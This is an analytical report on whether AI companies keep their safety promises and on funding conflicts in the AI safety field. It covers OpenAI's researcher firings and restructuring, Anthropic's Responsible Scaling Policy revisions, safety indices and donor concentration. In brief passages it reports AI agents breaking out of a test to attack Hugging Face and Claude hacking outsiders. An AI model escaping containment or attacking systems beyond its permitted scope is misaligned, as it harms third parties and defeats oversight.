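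OpenAI's security staff found that messages between some of the researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to disappear. The company suspected those researchers of passing him details of its model designs. It also had reason to worry about spies, because weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, but did not specify what the researchers had disclosed.

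Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they made public on 8 October. They denied being the source of the leak and wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations. If those norms had changed without warning, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

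Korbak's case is the most puzzling. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

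Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that managers had long ignored, and OpenAI may have enforced it because these particular people were inconvenient. An outsider would need the policies, the messages and some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing to settle the matter. Some of the messages have presumably disappeared, which makes it harder for either side to show whether there was a leak.

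In April 2024, before the exit terms changed, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, over alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about its poor security was the reason he was fired rather than warned. The commentary *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* calls this retaliation against a whistleblower if his account is true, and notes that OpenAI had not denied it.

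OpenAI's promise of May 2024 concerned what former employees could say, so the dismissals of 2026 don't show that the company went back on it. The three researchers published severe criticism a week after they lost their jobs, and the dispute has been about confidential information rather than disparagement. On this evidence the promise has held, but it never protected current employees. An employee who talks to outsiders about safety can still be fired and lose any unvested shares.

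It is unclear whether OpenAI punished the three for their views. Their warning that the dismissals would frighten colleagues is more plausible, because employees can become more careful about whom they talk to without knowing who was right.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also raised an earlier case, writing that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

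The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. They asked for a promise close to the one that the signers of the June 2024 letter wanted. It would be a much bigger concession for OpenAI than giving up the exit agreements, because the company would have to let employees decide when a risk justified revealing its secrets.

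## Checking claims that safety promises will not hold

OpenAI has so far kept its promise to free former staff from their exit agreements, but that promise was easy to keep. Critics also predict that once a rival catches up or investors grow impatient, AI companies will abandon safety promises that are harder to keep.

To test a prediction that a company will break a safety promise, a judge needs the promise's exact wording and date. The judge then writes down what conduct would break the promise and compares that with what the company did. Some promises are too vague to check this way. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team studying how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. But OpenAI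 had not said how much the team would get each year, so until the team closed, managers could have answered any complaint by saying that the rest would come later.

A company breaks a promise if it acts against the promise while the promise still applies. If it announces new terms first, it has rewritten the promise. Rewriting is more honest, because people can object or change their plans. But an employee who took a job because of the old promise, or a lawmaker who saw less need for regulation because of it, may lose just as much as if the company had broken it. A safety promise that a company can rewrite as soon as it becomes hard to keep gives little protection in the situation it was made for. The judge should therefore also ask who can change the promise and who can enforce it.

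### OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, it wrote that "the company is controlled by OpenAI Nonprofit's board" and that any profit above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. It later warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI would break its promise of nonprofit control if the nonprofit's board lost the power to choose who ran the company, and its promise to cap profits if investors received more than their caps allowed.

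On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to change both terms. The company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself, while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness". Investors who had put in $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years.

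A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. Two had authority over OpenAI: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Either could have sued to stop the plan.

Opponents took their case to the courts and to both attorneys general. The advocacy group Encode supported Musk's request for a court order against the conversion. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to submit a brief in Musk's case. They wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff. Later that month, other former employees, Geoffrey Hinton and several legal scholars signed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking Jennings and Bonta to keep the nonprofit in charge. A coalition of Californian charities was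 more concerned that the nonprofit would be paid too little for what it gave up.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Taylor's explanation is believable because Jennings and Bonta had the power to block the plan. Jennings was already reviewing it in December 2024, so the April letter can't have drawn her attention to it. But the former staff could tell both offices what OpenAI had promised employees, and the campaigners made clear that approving the plan would be unpopular. The critics probably influenced the result, though they would have been much less likely to succeed without officials who could enforce the promise.

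OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes.

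The critics did not save the profit caps. In their place, the Foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the Foundation would have owned $4 trillion under the old terms. With 26% it would own $1.3 trillion, plus any extra shares. But if OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the old terms would have left the Foundation with little or nothing. The new terms are therefore better for the Foundation unless OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is the situation the caps were meant for.

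The critics also won less independence for the Foundation than the formal structure suggests. The Foundation and the company had almost the same directors when the restructuring took effect, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. Nobody knows whether they would overrule the company if a lot of money were at stake. The last directors who tried, in November 2023, gave way to staff and investors within days.

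Critics predicted that OpenAI's promises about its structure would not hold, and they were partly right. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in formal control but openly dropped the profit caps. It changed its strategy in response to the campaign, which frontier labs rarely do.

California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and in November the state alleged that inadequate safeguards had made this foreseeable.

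### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards, such as protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The pledge did not depend on whether rivals paused too.

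No outsider could enforce Anthropic's pledge, and the company left itself two ways out of it. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

Critics soon noticed how much depended on Anthropic's goodwill. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued that the policy lacked standard parts of risk management and proposed calling such documents voluntary safety commitments. *What could be more topical on the EAF* recounts a later critic's argument that fundraising and competition guided Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards did.

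It is harder to say who predicted the outcome first. In the discussion under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled a long conversation at a 2024 conference in which Yudkowsky told Anthropic staff that such policies would not hold. Another replied that most people can't learn much from a prediction made in private. Yudkowsky may well have been right, but a fair count of private predictions would also have to include the critics' wrong ones that people have forgotten.

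Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it added in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under the stricter third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 that before training any model at the third level, it would define the fourth, including tests to give early warning of it. It later dropped the promise of warning tests. It left this out of the policy's main list of changes but discussed it in a marked-up copy linked from the same page, where few readers would have found it. When a journalist asked about this, Anthropic answered that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, which was true but did not cover the tests.

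### The February 2026 version

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it turned some future ones, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish overall risk reports and a detailed list of non-binding safety goals, and to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. GovAI's researchers said their initial reaction was "rather negative".

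Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that a pause by one company would not help anyone if its competitors kept going. Anthropic gave the same reason in its new policy, quoted by Futurism, writing that if careful companies stopped, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Scott Alexander had made almost the same argument in 2015 against giving AI away. Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

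The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but it was just as strong in September 2023, when Anthropic made its pledge without requiring that others pause too. Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn such policies into law and was disappointed that few did. But if its pledge depended on what others did, Anthropic should have said so from the start.

Karnofsky, who had been a critic in 2012, worked at Anthropic by then and defended the new version. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had always expected such commitments to work mainly by influencing regulation, and that he had generally discussed "escape clauses". But a passage quoted in the same discussion describes a company committing that, if needed, "we will delay AI deployment and/or development", which most readers would take as a promise about what the company itself would do.

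The critics disagreed about what the change meant. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to signal that it was open for business. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy and might still act responsibly. But he concluded that its experiment in self-restraint was over, and that outsiders would have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

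The prediction that Anthropic's pledge would not hold under competition was correct, and the company itself gave competition as a reason for the change. The evidence does not support the narrower charge that Anthropic broke its promise. It announced the new rule openly, and no public evidence shows that it trained a model while the old rule required it to stop.

Anthropic kept using the policy's reputation. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, a spokesperson claimed the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the RSP. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the RSP as setting out when to slow development. That description is partly accurate, because a conditional promise to do so remains, but a reader who remembered the 2023 version would have thought the company was still bound by much more than it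 was.

### How Anthropic compares with other companies

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the areas.

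| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
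| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38 points, compared with 1.34 between Anthropic and Meta.

Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework three months after dropping its pledge to pause. The reviewers urged it to restore the pledge, but they were grading the whole framework, and most other companies had vaguer frameworks or none. A good grade for a safety framework is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep its promises. No company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for AI that could match or exceed people, so by this panel's standards even the leader is badly unprepared.

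The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. These indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute, but they make up too little of the index to explain a large gap. The institute also can't check what companies report about themselves, and its evidence predates the Hugging Face attack.

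### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, defended the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). On 19 October Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied at length two days later, in a post that drew more than 800,000 views within hours (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

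*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced Calvin's list of nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its calls for caution, along with Amodei's answers. Four items concerned expansion. Anthropic had a team designing its own chips and had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power. It was using a great deal of that power to speed up AI research, and its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business from before his September call for a slowdown.

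That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it makes the prediction that safety promises will not hold more plausible. A company that owes suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars needs customers for increasingly capable models, so keeping any future promise to slow down will cost it more.

Two items concerned promises directly. They were the February change to the RSP and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin considered weaker than the RSP because it contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. The framework's weakness affects enforcement. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its published safety framework, and Anthropic wrote the compliance framework to satisfy that law. Calvin was in effect arguing that the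 weaker document is the one a court could enforce. Even then, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

The last three items were about what Anthropic had told officials and the public. Critics called the draft bill self-serving. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic had blamed "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and it later retracted part of this. The company had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that it could have handled all three better. In November he undercut the last comment himself, writing in a footnote that his "Race to the Top" still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

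Amodei countered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, refused to sell to companies controlled from China and clashed with the US Department of War over military uses of its models. It had limited biology questions so strictly that rivals used the limits as a selling point against it. His best example was the Mythos class of models, which Anthropic had in February 2026 but offered only to selected partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and released them generally. He estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

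Mowshowitz agreed that these choices were expensive, but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Outsiders can't easily tell which. The list is still good evidence against the view that Anthropic never puts safety ahead of revenue. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its promises, because Anthropic made most of these choices freely and can reverse them. None of the nine involved holding back the training of a more powerful model, which the 2023 pledge had covered.

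### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to oppose its "reckless attempt to amass power" for the supposed good of everyone.

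*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announced that the centre had "joined" a coalition, which understates its part. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) named the centre as the organiser, and both of the statement's contact addresses belong to it. The centre reported in its newsletter that there were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The signers included people who had criticised one another for years. Nate Soares of MIRI, Connor Leahy and the interpretability critics Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Stephen Casper think advanced AI may be extremely dangerous. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. The philosopher Émile Torres campaigns against the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement. Other signers included Lessig, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal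 in mathematics, several novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal.

Such a broad coalition is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one faction, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the signers can't all mean the same thing by a "safe AI company". If Anthropic stopped training models, Soares would be reassured, but Verdon presumably would not.

The complaint that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety pledges is partly right. Anthropic did weaken them, but it published the February change and discussed it with reporters, so "quietly" fits only some of the earlier revisions. The claim about self-improving AI is also partly right. Anthropic warns of the danger and uses Claude heavily to develop its successors, but Amodei has also asked for a legal speed limit on that process, which a company determined to build self-improving AI first would have little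 reason to want. The conclusion that Anthropic is not safe can only be tested against a standard. Anthropic does poorly by the absolute standard the panel used in the AI Safety Index, but better than every other company graded. David Krueger, who served on the panel, signed the statement, as did the Future of Life Institute's chair and president. Their signatures are consistent with the index, because a company can be the safest of those graded and still not be safe enough.

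The statement's introduction singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a defensible reason to hold Anthropic to its word, but by the same reasoning, a lab that promised nothing would, oddly, escape criticism. Critics who want companies to make promises should also criticise those that never made any.

The next day, Soares published a fuller argument, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was not sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. But he argued that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. A company could keep every written commitment and still fail to meet this higher standard.

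### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

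Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also began a trial in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait four to six times as long.

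Public criticism may have affected when and how Amodei announced the delay more than the decision itself. The announcement came 12 days after the statement and 11 days after more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. But Anthropic had started moving staff earlier, and a company does not usually reschedule its largest training run in 12 days. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. On 5 December, however, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model has a strong reason to guard its weights, regardless of criticism.

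Investors did not punish Anthropic for it. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though that may have had more to do with rumours of the cryptography result. The rise still gives some reason to doubt that public shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was still unconvinced by the broader strategy. He thought even the practices Anthropic wants rivals to copy were "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so competing to adopt them would not make up for a race to build it.

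The delay is the closest Anthropic has come to doing what it promised in 2023, and it came nine months after the company dropped the promise. Karnofsky's side can argue that good judgement achieved what the pledge was meant to achieve. Critics can reply that the old policy would have required a pause if safeguards were missing, whereas Amodei can end this delay whenever he is satisfied. He wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by January 2027. Outsiders should be able to learn whether training has started by then, but they will need the evaluators working inside the company to tell them whether Anthropic was ready.

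## Checking claims about funding and conflicts of interest

Outsiders will trust an evaluator less if its salaries depend on the company it evaluates. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from frontier lab employees.

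Critics of the field's funding often make three claims at once: that too much money comes from one source, that somebody hid a tie, and that the tie distorted a judgement. Grant records can usually settle the first claim. To show that somebody hid a tie, a critic needs to know when it began, when it became public, and who needed to know about it before then. Distorted judgement is much harder to prove, because a person without the tie might have reached the same conclusion. The best evidence is what the person thought before the tie existed, or what people without it concluded from the same facts.

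### Hoffman's complaint about self-recommendation

In *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that the movement was using people's trust in it as evidence that it deserved more trust. GiveWell measured its impact by how much attention and money its recommendations attracted. As far as Hoffman could tell, it had never checked whether the money did as much good as it had predicted. He thought Open Philanthropy had then relied on GiveWell's reputation to make grants that were even harder to check, including one that came with a seat on OpenAI's board.

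His most concrete example was EA Funds, which let small donors leave their giving decisions to an expert. Staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy managed all four funds. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy managed two, one of which could give money to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that ran EA Funds and where Beckstead was a trustee. An employee of the centre replied that EA Funds was a trial version and that the centre did not plan to rely only on Open Philanthropy's staff. New committees took over Beckstead's two funds in 2018, after donors also complained that he made grants too slowly.

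Hoffman was right about who controlled the funds, but he did not show that those people had chosen badly. His point about measurement still applies to AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger cited MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, as a successful early bet. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. This shows that the programme supplies the field with people, but it does not show that the field has made AI safer. Some of those alumni presumably work for other groups that Coefficient funds.

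### How concentrated the money is

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, estimates what the main philanthropic funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
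| All others listed | 29 | 50 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. For AI safety, that number is about 1.8 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. These figures are rough because some money is counted twice and many of the amounts are guesses.

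Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, over 20 of them according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), so funding decisions may be more concentrated than the money. A Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Groups that Coefficient rejects have few other places to apply, and groups it funds have good reason to keep it happy. The post also acknowledges that AI safety has more independent funders than some of the other causes Coefficient supports.

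Coefficient accepts much of this criticism. In October 2025 it conceded that it and its main donors provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and asked others to correct its "blind spots". As an example, it said it had been slow to see that more capable models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had been making independent grants in the meantime. Such delays hold back much of the field when one funder provides most of the money. Coefficient raised its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

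### The collapse of FTX

The field briefly had a second very large funder. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX's administrators later investigated $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, so groups that had already received money could not be sure of keeping it.

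Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost grants, which made the field more dependent on it than before. The Future Fund had also been less independent of Open Philanthropy than it looked, because Beckstead, who ran it, had come from there and had managed two of the funds Hoffman criticised. The Future Fund therefore gave the field more money but little independent judgement about how to spend it.

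Having several funders also protects the field less if they are likely to lose their money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, and the largest new source of donations is likely to be Anthropic's shares. If AI companies lost most of their value, both sources would shrink. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that the danger of having to return donations is smaller than it was with FTX, because even after a crash, nobody could reclaim gifts that Anthropic's staff had already made from shares they had earned legitimately.

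### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If 1% of that went to AI safety in a single year, it would exceed what Coefficient expects to give the field in 2026. But Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, as *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

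The prospect of funding can affect what people say. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

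Donations can influence the field without any donor making threats. If Anthropic's staff give to groups whose work they admire, groups that want Anthropic to stop will receive less. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may simply think protests don't work, and its refusal is consistent with either explanation.

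In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said some groups had agreed with *The MisAnthropic Statement* but feared for their funding if they signed. He did not name them. His centre had organised the statement, so he had an interest in suggesting it had more support than the signatures showed.

The claim is plausible but unresolved. A group could confirm it publicly, but one that fears for its funding is unlikely to. A journalist could read the groups' messages and report how many mentioned money, without naming the groups. The list of signers is weak evidence. It includes the heads of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which probably expect little funding from Anthropic's staff, but these two signers also had the strongest disagreements with Anthropic.

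Grant records from 2027 onwards could help show whether the fear was justified, if Anthropic's staff go on to give very different amounts to similar groups that did and did not sign. But the records could not show whether people were really afraid in November 2026, because people can stay silent to avoid a punishment that nobody intended.

### Funded staff in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped create. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or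 biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million that spring to RAND, a large think tank. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it, and in September he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors.

Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to human extinction and away from present harms such as bias. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would push the government to require licences that only the largest companies could afford.

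Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not promote particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". This casts some doubt on Zwetsloot's denial but does not disprove it, because Open Philanthropy also wrote in the document that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most, because smaller companies would not build such models.

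Politico's reporting on the money was correct, but the charge of secrecy was only partly right. Fortune (2023) summarised the story as an organisation "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon's website named the fellows and their workplaces. Outsiders could not easily see how the grants, the fellows and the seats at Anthropic were connected. A RAND researcher had also sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the proposal wasn't final.

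The evidence that the network had influence is good. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Whether donors distorted the advice is much less clear. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 while Altman supported it, so the companies had no shared position for the fellows to follow, and Congress has not created a licensing system.

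Two of the ties soon ended. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, and the company said he wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Politico had raised this conflict two months earlier, so its report probably contributed to his decision. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024 to concentrate on Open Philanthropy.

The fellowships continued, and Republicans joined the criticism. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that funded AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quoted the letters but cautioned that officials' ties to a think tank did not mean that its donors dictated their opinions.

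By July 2026, Anthropic was directly and openly funding policy advocacy, having given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic 2026). That is more than 13 times the cost of the first Horizon fellows.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funds, released FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not add a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support until after this announcement.

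In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, quickly admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch then published details of what OpenAI owned and could see.

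The claim that Epoch hid the tie is correct. The mathematicians most needed to know about it, since some might have refused to take part. There is no good evidence that the money distorted Epoch's results. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. A group that wanted to please its funder would have been unlikely to publish that result. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computing power.

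### Hendrycks's shares

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. In July, the news site Pirate Wires pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might gain customers if the bill became law. Within days, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares.

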